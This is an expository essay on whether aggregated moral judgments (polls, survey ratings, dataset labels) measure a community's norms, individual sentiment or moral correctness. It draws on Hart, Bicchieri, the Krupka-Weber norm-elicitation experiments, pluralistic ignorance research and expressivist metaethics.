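# What aggregated human moral judgments measure: social norms, individual sentiment or moral correctness

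## Three questions a moral judgment can answer

An aggregated moral judgment is the single result of combining many people's answers to a moral question. A pollster asks a thousand adults whether divorce is acceptable and publishes a percentage. A psychologist averages the ratings that students give to a story about a lie. A company pays people to mark short descriptions of conduct as right or wrong, and trains a computer program on the majority's answers. Interpreting these results is harder than calculating them. A result might describe the rules of a community or the feelings of the people who answered, or it might have some bearing on whether the conduct is wrong.

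In an invented village of 100 adults, 30 disapprove of marrying without parental consent, but 90 believe that most of their neighbours disapprove of it. Nearly all couples get their parents' consent before they marry, and they expect other couples to do the same. A visitor could ask three different questions about marrying without consent: "Does the village consider it wrong?", "Do you disapprove of it?" and "Is it wrong?" The visitor might well mistake these for the same question.

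The village considers it wrong to break the consent rule, at least in the sense that it has a social norm against doing so. A rule is a social norm when members of a group mostly follow it, expect one another to follow it, and believe the others disapprove of breaking it. The consent rule meets all three conditions. A bride who ignored it would surprise people and would expect gossip.

But when asked whether they themselves disapprove, 70 villagers say no and 30 say yes. This question is about sentiment, meaning a person's own approval or disapproval. Since 90 villagers think that most of their neighbours disapprove and only 30 do, at least 60 don't mind such marriages themselves but think that most other people do. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think.

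The third question is whether it is wrong. This is a question about moral correctness, meaning whether a moral judgment is right, regardless of whether anyone holds it. One villager says it is wrong because parents who brought up a child have earned a say in the child's marriage. Another says it isn't, because grown adults may marry whom they like. They can agree on every figure above and still disagree about this. A more careful census wouldn't settle their disagreement, and neither would a change in the figures. Suppose a persuasive preacher raises the 30 to 95. The second villager now has more opponents, but she has no new reason to think she is mistaken unless she also thinks her neighbours are good judges of such things. That extra belief is a bridge principle, a premise that would let her infer "this is wrong" from "most people judge this wrong".

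Norms can also matter to the moral question in a more limited way. If everyone expects couples to ask, then marrying without asking may humiliate the parents, and it is plausibly wrong to humiliate people for no good reason. This argument is reasonable, but its premise that needless humiliation is wrong doesn't come from the census.

### Two senses of "morality"

The word "morality" has a similar ambiguity. In the January 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the philosophers Gert and Gert separate a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain specified conditions. (More generally, a descriptive claim says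 what people do or believe, and a normative claim says what they should do or what is right.)

They compare this with food. One can ask what people regard as food, which includes some indigestible things and leaves out many nourishing ones. One can also ask what people would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. People can theorise about what it would be rational to eat even though actual diets are messy.

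The normative definition concerns what people would endorse under specified conditions. Those conditions may never have held anywhere, so it is possible that no society, group or individual has ever endorsed morality in the normative sense. Even a village's unanimous agreement would therefore not guarantee that its code is morality in this sense. The two senses also differ in what accepting a claim about morality commits a person to. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that an outsider can accept an account of a group's morality, in the descriptive sense, without changing how she thinks she should behave. An anthropologist can record that the village forbids marriage without consent and still see nothing wrong with eloping herself. If she came to believe that morality in the normative sense forbids it, she would have to regard her own elopement as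 immoral.

Neither definition is complete, because societies endorse laws and religious rules as well as moral ones, and all rational people might also endorse a code of prudence. A full definition has to add what makes a code a moral code. The same problem arises in questionnaires, where a villager who says that marrying without consent is wrong may think of consent as a custom, like the seating order at the wedding. Psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel separate acts that people judge wrong only because of a convention or an authority's say-so from acts that people would judge wrong without either, though other psychologists reject the distinction.

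In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), the legal philosopher Hart made a distinction similar to the one between the two senses. In 1957 a British committee had recommended decriminalising private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The judge Patrick Devlin attacked the committee's reasoning and argued that suppressing vice is the law's business. To clarify the dispute, Hart revived two terms from the nineteenth-century utilitarians. Positive morality is the morality that a social group actually accepts and shares. Critical morality consists of the general moral principles that people use to criticise social institutions, including positive morality.

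Hart argued that whether the law should enforce morality is itself a moral question, so nobody can settle it by showing that some society thinks such enforcement is right. He gave the example of societies that condemned association between white and black people as immoral and punished it by law. He wrote that the existence of such societies "still leaves our question to be argued".

It is hard to argue that common belief should govern without appealing to something other than common belief. Devlin came close to saying that what matters is how many people hold a belief. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he wrote that the lawmaker has to ascertain "not the true belief but the common belief". Yet even he did not rest his whole case on this. He relied on the principle that any society may take the steps it needs to preserve its own existence.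 Hart noticed that Devlin offered this as a rational principle for judging societies, not as another belief that English people happened to hold.

So both distinctions separate what people hold from what is right, but they are less useful for separating the village's norm from the villagers' sentiments. The descriptive sense of "morality" covers both societies and individuals. Positive morality is what a group accepts and shares, which doesn't quite describe a rule that nearly everyone follows but only 30 people believe in. A later passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defining morality partly helps. Endorsing a code can mean advocating it to others or accepting it oneself, and a hypocrite can advocate a code that he doesn't accept. If the villagers all tell their children to ask for consent, the village endorses the rule in the sense of advocating it, though the 30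 may be the only ones who accept it.

Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, an article for an encyclopedia of cognitive science, explains that scientists who study morality have typically studied what people judge to be good or bad, rather than what actually is good or bad. He adds that this descriptive research can shed light on normative matters if right and wrong are products of human minds and societies. Philosophers disagree about whether they are.

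### What "wrong" might mean

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments mean and whether they can be true. Four metaethical positions matter for interpreting a tally of moral judgments.

*Moral Anti-Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines moral realism as the view that moral facts exist objectively. If there is such a fact about marrying without consent, all 100 villagers could be wrong about it.

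Moral relativism ties right and wrong to the standards of a society, or sometimes of an individual. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a crude version in which "right" means "right for a given society", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the limits of law attributes this version to Devlin.

Subjectivism is the view that people who make moral judgments are reporting their own attitudes. On this view, "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", and it is false if the speaker doesn't disapprove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism calls this usage of the term entrenched.

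According to *Expressivism* (van Roojen, 2015), expressivists hold that simple moral sentences conventionally express attitudes for or against something, rather than beliefs. On this view, saying "stealing is wrong" is closer to booing stealing than to reporting that one disapproves of it. Most contemporary expressivists still try to vindicate ordinary moral talk.

The counts are the same under all of these positions. A realist and an expressivist who surveyed the village would both find 30 people who disapprove of the marriage, but they would disagree about what those people are doing when they call it wrong and what, if anything, could make them right.

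### From a question to a label

Much of the moral data that researchers now collect consists of labels. A label is the answer that the makers of a dataset attach to an item.

1. They write or collect an item, such as "Ana marries without asking her parents."
2. They choose a question and a set of permitted answers, such as "Is this wrong?" with yes or no.
3. They recruit annotators, the people who will judge the items, and show each item to several of them.
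4. They record each annotator's answer.
5. They apply an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or a mean, which turns the many answers into one result.
6. They attach the result to the item.

Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the answers of *n* annotators, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mean is *m* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*, and a majority vote gives the label "wrong" when *m* is greater than one half. Suppose the dataset's makers hire the whole village and everyone answers sincerely.

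| Question about Ana's marriage | Yes answers | Mean | Label by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do most of your neighbours disapprove of this? | 90 | 0.90 | wrong |
| Do you disapprove of this? | 30 | 0.30 | not wrong |
| Is this wrong? | The case doesn't fix a number | – | – |

The same people have given the same item opposite labels. Someone who saw only the dataset, with "wrong" or "not wrong" beside Ana's name, could not tell which question those people had answered.

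The choices in the later steps also matter. A majority vote hides the minority that a mean of 0.30 shows. Most dataset makers can't afford 100 annotators per item. If they pick five villagers at random and ask each whether she disapproves, there is about a 16% chance that three or more will come from the 30 who do. The label then flips to "wrong", although the village as a whole would have voted the other way.

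The empty row of the table is the most important one because "Is this wrong?" is such a natural question to ask. On its face the question is about moral correctness, but an annotator may answer by thinking of what people in her village forbid or by consulting her own feelings. Suppose half of the villagers take it as a question about the village's rules and half as a question about their own disapproval, and each half has the same mix of opinions as the whole. The first half gives 45 yes answers and the second gives 15, so the total is 60 and the majority label is "wrong". That total is neither the number of people who disapprove nor the number who believe that their neighbours do. It depends on how the villagers read the question, and it would have been lower if more of them had consulted their feelings.

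Even when everyone reads the question the same way, people can still draw the wrong conclusion from the total. Ninety villagers say that most of their neighbours disapprove. A reader who also knows that nearly everyone complies can reasonably conclude that the village has a norm against such marriages. It would be false to conclude that most of the villagers themselves disapprove. To conclude that Ana did something wrong, the reader would need a bridge principle, which extra annotators cannot supply. Interpreting any label therefore requires distinguishing what the question asks, what the respondent answers, and what other people take the total to show.

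Totals like these now help to train and test AI systems. Developers train models on moral labels, or on people's choices between two model outputs, and test them by checking how well their answers match the labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defining morality predicts that people will use some definition of morality both to gather training data and to set benchmarks for acceptable AI systems. Its 2025 revision says that there is no small, widely shared set of benchmarks for moral alignment, and calls this unsurprising because there is no widely shared definition of morality either. The entry cites a 2023 survey of nearly 100 papers on moral issues connected with AI, in which Karina Vida, Judith Simon and Anne Lauscher found it unclear whether researchers were treating morality purely empirically or also normatively. The label on Ana's item, for example, could be read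 as only a description of the villagers or also as a judgment on her marriage.

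## Judgments as reports of a community's norms

If the label on Ana's marriage describes the villagers, it is true or false in the same way as a census figure. What would make it true depends on what a social norm is, and especially on whether people have to approve of a rule for it to be their norm. Philosophers disagree about this, and the answer affects which question a pollster should ask.

### What makes a rule a norm

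In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined social norms in terms of expectations. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions: that enough others follow it, and that enough others think one ought to follow it (and may punish those who don't). Bicchieri calls a person's belief about what others do an empirical expectation, and her belief about what others think she should do a normative expectation. A review of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes the view as saying that people have a conditional preference to conform, which depends on both kinds of expectation.

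A norm can exist in this sense even if nobody obeys it. Suppose every commuter at a station is willing to queue if the others queue and expect her to. If the commuters have only ever seen people push, they will all push. The queueing norm still exists because they are willing to queue under those conditions, but nobody has the expectations that would lead them to follow it.

On this account, a village can have a social norm against marrying without consent even if the villagers don't personally disapprove of it. The villagers already have both expectations, but the story leaves open whether their willingness to comply depends on them. Marta privately thinks that couples may decide for themselves, but she asked her parents anyway because everyone asks and she didn't want the gossip. Her preference for complying is therefore conditional on those expectations. Her neighbour Josef would have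 asked even if nobody else did. The village has a social norm in Bicchieri's sense if it contains enough people like Marta. If everyone were like Josef, the villagers would behave in the same way, but they would be acting on a moral conviction they all happened to share.

Marta's compliance also helps sustain the rule, because her neighbours see her ask and conclude that she believes in asking. Philosophers in this tradition treat norms as equilibria, stable patterns in which each person's behaviour makes sense given what she expects of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, self-fulfilling expectations support such patterns, and many norms are inefficient or even widely unpopular.

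Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood defend a different account in *Explaining Norms* (2013). They think norms are clusters of normative attitudes whose function is to make people accountable to one another. A principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of the members hold the matching attitudes and a significant proportion know this. The lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns* quote their remark that norms are "characterized by general acceptance of particular normative principles" within a group.

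The village probably fails this test. Only 30 of its 100 adults disapprove, which is hardly general acceptance. The 90 who think that most of their neighbours disapprove don't know this, because it is false. The verdict is open to argument, because disapproval isn't the only normative attitude. A villager who has no objection to Ana's marriage may still feel entitled to an explanation from her, which is a way of holding her to account. But unless a good many of the other 70 feel like this, the villagers are mistaken in thinking that they have a norm.

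If Brennan and his co-authors are right, a poll of private attitudes measures part of the norm itself. On Bicchieri's account, a norm can exist without those attitudes, so a pollster has to ask people what they expect of one another. Her account is closer to the three conditions that the consent rule meets, since none of them involves private approval. It also predicts that if someone published the village's true figures, Marta would stop asking for consent once she expected others to stop, while Josef would keep asking.

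### Saying "wrong" without meaning it

Researchers can ask people about their expectations directly, with a question such as "Do your neighbours think this is wrong?" But people also report norms when nobody has asked them to, and they use the same words that they use to condemn, which makes it hard to tell the reports from the condemnations.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart distinguished two points of view on a group's rules. People who take the internal point of view accept the rules, guide their own conduct by them and criticise those who break them. People who take the external point of view observe the group without accepting its rules. An extreme external observer would record only that drivers tend to stop when a light turns red, as he might record that clouds come before rain. A more perceptive one would notice that the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. He could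 say that they accept a rule about red lights without accepting it himself.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who had studied under Hart, pointed out that outsiders often state a community's norms without saying that "they" hold them. He called such remarks detached statements. His example is a Catholic expert on rabbinical law who tells an Orthodox Jewish friend "You ought to do this", not "Your rabbis believe that you ought to do this". The expert is speaking from the point of view of a person who accepts the law, though both friends know that he doesn't accept it himself.

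R. M. Hare had made a similar point in *The Language of Morals* (1952), that people sometimes use moral words in inverted commas, to allude to other people's value judgments without making one. Marta might tell her niece that eloping is "wrong", meaning only that the village will punish her for it. Hare also distinguished three things people might mean by "I ought to do this": that the act is necessary to conform to the generally accepted standard, that they have a feeling that they ought to do it, or that they really ought to do it. He thought that people seldom ask themselves which they mean, because the three usually coincide in someone with a conventional upbringing.

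Raz's detached statements differ slightly from Hare's inverted-commas uses. If Marta means that the village disapproves of eloping, whether she is right depends on what the villagers think. Raz's expert reasons from the law rather than reporting what anybody thinks, so he can answer his friend even if no rabbi has considered the problem. In the same way, a villager could work out whether an orphan needs her uncle's consent even if nobody has ever discussed orphans. So someone can answer "wrong" on a community's behalf in at least two ways, by estimating what its members think or by applying their rule.

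In conversation, tone and context usually show whether the speaker endorses the verdict. Marta's report of the rule and Josef's condemnation would look identical on a survey form, because a ticked box has no tone.

### Paying people to match one another

One way around this is to give people a reason to report the norm rather than their own opinions. The economists Krupka and Weber invented a way to do this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). They define a norm as a collective perception of how appropriate each available action is. They are interested in what people jointly recognise that one should do, which can differ from what people usually do.

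Krupka and Weber tried the method on the dictator game, a standard laboratory exercise. In the ordinary version, the experimenter gives one player $10 and another player nothing. The first player, the "dictator", decides how much of the $10 to hand over, in whole dollars, and the other player has to accept it. In a "bully" version, both players start with $5, and the dictator may give up to $5 or take up to $5. The same eleven final divisions are possible in both versions, which differ only in what the dictator does to reach them. To finish with $8, for example, the dictator gives $2 in the ordinary version and takes $3 in the bully version.

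The raters did not play the game themselves. They read a description of one version, with all eleven actions listed, and rated each action as "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate". Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because people might have chosen it just because it was in the middle. At the end of the session, the experimenter picked one situation and one action at random. Only raters whose rating of that action was the most common one in the room received a bonus, which was $5 or $10 depending on the site.

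The bonus makes the task a coordination game, in which raters earn money by choosing what the others choose. A rater who privately thinks it fine to keep all the money, but expects the others to call it very inappropriate, can expect to earn more by giving that rating too. In principle the raters could coordinate on anything, and would all collect the bonus even if they ticked the leftmost box every time. Krupka and Weber assume that raters who can't communicate will look for something everyone recognises, and that a shared norm is the obvious candidate.

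The four answers were scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, then averaged. The 199 raters, 107 for the ordinary game and 92 for the bully game, gave these averages for the divisions that left the dictator with at least half.

| Final division (dictator, other player) | Ordinary game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
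| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

So the raters considered taking worse than giving too little, even when everyone ended up with the same money. The difference was highly statistically significant for the divisions from $9–$1 to $6–$4. An even larger difference appeared in a version where the dictator could quietly leave with $10 and the other player would never learn that there had been a game. Leaving scored −0.07, although the players ended up with the same money as when a dictator played and kept everything.

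Krupka and Weber then had 106 other students play as dictators for real money. The selfish options had all been rated worse, relative to the equal split, in the bully game than in the ordinary game, so more dictators should have split the money equally in the bully game. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 18 of 49 dictators (37%) did so, compared with 8 of 48 (17%) in the ordinary game. The ratings also implied that a dictator who was going to take something in the bully game might as well take everything. Of the dictators who left the other player with less than $5, 52% left nothing in the bully game, compared with 40% in the ordinary game.

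To estimate how much the dictators cared about appropriateness, Krupka and Weber assumed that each action *a* has a value of

*u*(*a*) = *βπ*(*a*) + *γN*(*a*),

where *π*(*a*) is the money the dictator keeps, *N*(*a*) is the average rating, and *β* and *γ* are the weights on each. Moving from a rating of −1 to a rating of 1 adds 2*γ* to the value of an action, and this is worth 2*γ*/*β* dollars. Their estimates were *β* = 0.656 and *γ* = 1.858, so a typical dictator would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. In data from an earlier experiment with $5 at stake, the figure was only $2.67, so it isn't a constant of human nature.

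These results show that the ratings aren't simply guesses about what people do. In the ordinary game, 83% of raters called the equal split very appropriate, but only 8 of the 52 dictators chose it.

### Do the ratings measure a norm?

The main result held up when Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the rating experiment online with 751 Americans. Those who did the paid matching task again rated taking below giving, by an average of 0.22 points across the five divisions that favour the dictator. Only 3 of the 22 average ratings differed significantly from the originals.

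But in the replication, Huffman and colleagues checked whether people understood the instructions before they began, and nearly half of those assigned to the matching task got it wrong on their first try. The mistake is understandable, because raters are asked what they believe but earn the bonus by predicting what others will say. Another group rated the actions without matching or a bonus. Fewer than one in ten of them misunderstood the task, and their ratings of taking and giving differed by about 0.43 points, nearly double the difference in the matching task.

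Huffman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure what the others will say may fall back on the final division of money, which is easy to agree on and is the same in both games. That would shrink the gap. It would also illustrate a broader objection to the matching method, which Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2021) tested in *The coordinating power of social norms*. If something other than the norm stands out more, people may coordinate on that, and the experimenter will mistake it for a norm. In experiments with more than 3,000 people, Fallucchi and Nosenzo introduced rival features that people might have matched on. The method proved robust, especially where people had clear expectations about proper behaviour. The results therefore give more support to using the method for clear cases, such as a dictator keeping all the money, than for contested questions, where an investigator would most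 like to know whether a norm exists.

A more basic worry is that the same ratings could summarize private opinions. If most people think that taking is worse than giving too little, and most people know that others think so, then asking about the norm and asking about sentiment will produce the same ratings. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found this pattern in the ordinary dictator game. He tested six versions of the instructions on 1,228 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Four versions used the matching bonus. In the other two, people were paid a flat fee and either gave their own view of each action or said how most others would rate it. Ratings in these two versions did not differ significantly from those in any of the bonus versions.

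König-Kersting attributes this result to the close fit between personal beliefs and the norm in this game, and warns against expecting it where they diverge. In his first experiment, only 52% of participants could say afterwards whether their task had been to give their own view or to predict other people's. Those who had misunderstood gave much the same ratings as those who had understood. This confusion did no harm in the dictator game because both questions had the same answer, but it would badly distort the results in Ana's village, where the answers differ.

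So the dictator game is a poor test of whether matching measures norms. A better test needs people whose own views differ from those of the group they are asked about. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, looked for such people among 155 students at an American business school, 46 of whom were born in 18 other countries. The students read about someone who could tip anything from nothing to 20% on a $10 lunch, and they rated each tip three times. In one round they tried to match the ratings of other students at the university, in another those of participants born in their own country, and in the last they gave their personal opinions.

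The students born abroad thought, on average, that the best tip was 15.57% of the bill. When they tried to match the answers of other students at the university, their average rose to 16.56%. The difference is only about one percentage point, or ten cents on the lunch, but it was statistically significant. Among the American-born students, the personal answer (16.94%) and the matched answer (16.66%) didn't differ significantly. The students also rated arriving early or late for a meeting in the library. For students born abroad, the personal and matched ratings didn't differ significantly, whether their home countries were more or less punctual than the United States.

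Changing the group students tried to match had a larger effect. Students from countries with lower tipping norms gave answers about three percentage points lower when they tried to match their compatriots than when they tried to match the university. Their answers for their compatriots also tended to be higher for countries where travel guides report a higher customary tip, with a correlation of 0.40. This is the best evidence that matching can capture a norm, because a student's private opinion doesn't change when an experimenter names a different group.

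The gap between matched and personal answers is weaker evidence, partly because it is small. The personal ratings always came last, so students who had just rated the same tips twice may have stuck close to their earlier answers. The levels the students gave aren't exact either. The guides put the American norm at 12%, well below the American students' answers, though some of those guides were decades old.

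People can also tell the two questions apart when the instructions make the difference clear. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, asked 250 participants in Cologne to rate actions in several games, once according to "the opinion of the society" and once according to their own. Only the ratings of society's opinion carried a bonus for matching. In the dictator game, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.72 but differed in half of all cases. When the same people played the games about four weeks later, both sets helped to predict what they did, which suggests that the two questions measured different things.

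This doesn't contradict König-Kersting's results. Averages can match even when many individuals see a difference between their own view and society's, because participants who think they are stricter than society can offset those who think they are more lenient.

### When a community misjudges itself

The differences don't cancel when most people misjudge the others' views in the same direction. This shared error, called pluralistic ignorance, occurs in the village, and Bašić and Verrina mention racial segregation in the United States as a real example.

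Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied a more recent case in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). By custom, Saudi husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives took a job. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in sessions of about 30. Each man said privately whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many of the others in his session agreed. About 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and nearly three quarters of the men guessed too low.

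The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their session had agreed. At the end, every man could either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had been told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives, and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The researchers couldn't show a reliable increase in the number employed.

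Some men may have said they agreed only to please the researcher, but they would have had little reason to give up a gift card after hearing about other men's answers. Bicchieri would expect this change in behaviour from people who had held back because of what they thought others would think. The case is milder than Ana's village, though. Since the average guess was 63%, many of these men must have realised that a majority agreed with them but underestimated its size.

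The matching method rewards agreement rather than accuracy. If Krupka and Weber used it in Ana's village, the 90 who think that most of their neighbours disapprove would probably rate her marriage as inappropriate, match one another and collect the bonus. Bicchieri and other researchers have used a different procedure, in which one group gives its personal opinions and a second group earns money by guessing what the first group said. If the villagers gave their opinions honestly, those same 90 would guess wrong and earn nothing. Their answers would be similar under both procedures and would reveal what the villagers expect of one another, but only the second procedure also collects the private opinions that show those expectations to be false.

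If a norm depends on what people expect of one another, an average of private opinions can therefore stand in for it only when people's estimates of their group's approval are accurate on average. The error is the difference between average private approval and the average estimate. It was small in the dictator game, where people mostly judged their fellow participants correctly. In Riyadh, private approval averaged 87% and estimated approval averaged 63%, so a poll of private opinions would have overstated the approval that men expected from one another by 24 percentage points.

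The respondents also have to belong to the group whose norm is being measured. A poll of the foreign-born business students would have put the proper tip slightly below what they believed the university's norm to be, even though none of them was confused.

Large errors are most likely where people can see one another comply but rarely hear one another's doubts. The villagers watch couple after couple ask for consent, and nobody says that she did it only to avoid gossip. Private opinion can also change faster than people notice, and then a poll of it will suggest that a norm has gone while everyone still obeys it. Private answers alone would not reveal this, so a pollster has to ask people both what they think and what they expect the others to think. Someone who agrees with Brennan and his co-authors would instead describe a large gap between the answers as a community's false belief that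 it has a norm, but she would need the same two questions to find it.

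## Judgments as expressions of individual sentiment

Even when a pollster has the villagers' private answers, it isn't obvious what those answers convey. Suppose Josef says that marrying without consent is wrong, and he is speaking for himself rather than reporting the village's rule. On one old account, he is voicing a feeling. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that people can't tell virtue from vice by reason alone. They rely on how they feel when they contemplate an action or a character. Virtue gives them a pleasant feeling and vice an uneasy one, so he concluded that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

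Hume held that the feeling behind a moral judgment is usually so gentle that people mistake it for a thought. This would explain why Josef might say he felt nothing when he ticked the box.

Hume is less clear about whether Josef is describing his feeling or expressing it. In one passage he writes that a person who calls an action vicious means only that he feels a sentiment of blame when he contemplates it, which sounds like a description. In another he writes that being pleased by a character in a particular way already amounts to feeling that it is virtuous, and that we don't infer its virtue from the pleasure. Twentieth-century philosophers developed these two ideas into rival theories.

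### Reporting an attitude and expressing one

According to subjectivism, Josef is reporting his own disapproval. The usual objection is that this view can't account for moral disagreement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says that it is permitted. If subjectivism is right, Jane believes that she disapproves of eating meat, and Eric believes that he doesn't. Both beliefs can be true, so Jane and Eric haven't contradicted each other any more than two people who each give their own date of birth. G. E. Moore made this objection in 1912, and many philosophers still find it convincing because Jane and Eric certainly seem to disagree.

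A. J. Ayer thought that subjectivists had confused reporting a feeling with expressing one. A man can report boredom by saying "I am bored", or express it by his tone of voice while talking about something else. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer claimed that moral words work like that tone of voice. Someone who says "Stealing money is wrong" might as well write "Stealing money!!", with exclamation marks that by convention show moral disapproval. The sentence states nothing, so it can't be true or false.

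Jane and Eric don't contradict each other on this view either, because two exclamations can't be contradictory. Ayer accepted this consequence. He thought that when people seem to argue about values, they are really arguing about facts, such as what a person intended or what her action will cause.

Charles Stevenson, who developed a similar theory at about the same time, better explained what Jane and Eric are doing. He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. If one friend wants to spend the evening at the cinema and the other wants to hear a symphony, they may agree about every fact and still disagree, because they can't both get their way. Jane and Eric disagree in attitude because she wants people to stop eating meat and he doesn't. Stevenson's first, rough analysis of "This is wrong" was "I disapprove of this; do so as well", which combines a report with an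 attempt to influence the listener.

A subjectivist can admit that what Jane and Eric say is compatible and add, borrowing Stevenson's idea, that their attitudes still clash. To observers, though, this seems like a concession, because Eric would naturally reply "No, that's false" rather than "I see, but I feel differently".

Later expressivists gave fuller accounts of the attitude. Allan Gibbard argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that a person who calls an action wrong expresses acceptance of norms that make it appropriate for the agent to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. Simon Blackburn tried to show that people who begin with only attitudes can still earn the right to talk about moral truth.

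In the village poll on marrying without consent, the pollster asked whether people disapproved, so on either theory the answers were reports of their own attitudes, and all 100 could be true. If she had asked "Is it wrong?" and received the same answers, a subjectivist would still treat them as 100 compatible reports, but an expressivist would say that 30 people had taken a stand against such marriages and 70 had refused to join them.

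Subjectivists and expressivists also differ about mistakes. A subjectivist thinks Josef could sincerely say "It's wrong" and be mistaken because he has misread his own attitude. He may have repeated his father's opinions for so long that he hasn't noticed he no longer shares them. An expressivist thinks Josef's answer expresses his attitude rather than describing it, so the pollster should ask whether he was sincere, not whether he described himself accurately.

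### The Frege-Geach problem

Expressivism is most plausible for short sentences such as "Lying is wrong". In the 1960s Peter Geach pointed out that people also use moral words inside longer sentences, where they don't seem to express any attitude. He credited the underlying point to the logician Gottlob Frege. A version of his example goes like this:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
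3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is clearly valid. Someone who asserts line 1 condemns lying, but someone who sees nothing wrong with lying could accept line 2. So if the meaning of "lying is wrong" is the disapproval it expresses, the words seem to mean different things in lines 1 and 2, which would make the argument an equivocation. Subjectivists don't have this problem, because "I disapprove of lying" can keep its meaning after an "if".

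In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn replied that line 2 expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. The speaker disapproves of condemning lying without also condemning getting one's brother to lie. A person who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 therefore has the combination of attitudes they disapprove of.

Critics including Crispin Wright answered that this is the wrong kind of fault. Someone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third has made an error of logic, but a man who disapproves of smoking and smokes anyway has only failed to live up to his own standards.

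Gibbard's reply comes closer to logic by treating a moral judgment as ruling out sets of norms. Line 1 rules out every set that permits lying. Line 2 rules out every set that forbids lying but permits getting your brother to lie. Every remaining set forbids getting your brother to lie, so accepting the first two lines rules out rejecting the third. This account reproduces the pattern of valid argument very well, but philosophers still dispute whether it explains why the attitudes are inconsistent or just assumes that they are.

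The problem also arises in questionnaires. The 70 villagers who don't disapprove of marrying without consent could all agree with the statement "If marrying without consent is wrong, helping a friend to do it is wrong". A researcher who counted their agreement as disapproval would be mistaken, even though the statement contains the word "wrong".

### Disapproving of what one enjoys

Whether moral answers report sentiments or express them, only some sentiments count as moral. Hume observed that good music and good wine both give pleasure, but nobody would call the wine harmonious, because the pleasures are different. In the same way, the satisfaction we take in a person's character counts as moral approval only when we consider the character in general, "without reference to our particular interest". An enemy's courage hurts us, but we can still admire it. Hume admitted that people find this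 hard and tend to think their enemies vicious.

Hume returned to the contrast between self-interest and moral sentiment in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who calls someone his enemy or rival speaks "the language of self-love", but if he calls the same person vicious, he expresses a sentiment he expects his audience to share.

Hume also noticed that people sympathise more with their neighbours than with distant strangers, but give the same approval to the same good qualities in China as in England. He explained this by saying that they correct for their own position by taking a more general point of view. So even on his theory, the strength of a person's immediate feeling is a poor guide to her moral judgment.

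The economist John Harsanyi made a similar distinction in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). A person's subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, whether or not they come from self-interest. Her ethical preferences are those she has, or would have, on impersonal grounds alone. Harsanyi thought people might only rarely take this impersonal attitude. To make it precise, he imagined someone who chooses between situations and has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place in the one she chooses. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ measure how well each of *n* people fares, she should prefer the situation with the higher average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*.

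Suppose Tomas is at a dinner where somebody tells a cruel joke about another guest's stammer. He laughs and would happily hear it again, but he also thinks that nobody should have told it. If a pollster asks whether he liked the joke and whether he disapproves of it, he should answer yes to both questions, and he isn't confused or hypocritical in doing so.

Harsanyi's distinction explains this if the joke gives nine people one unit of pleasure each and takes 20 units from the tenth. Tomas subjectively prefers the joke because he gains a unit. But the average change in pleasure is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so on impersonal grounds he prefers that nobody tell it.

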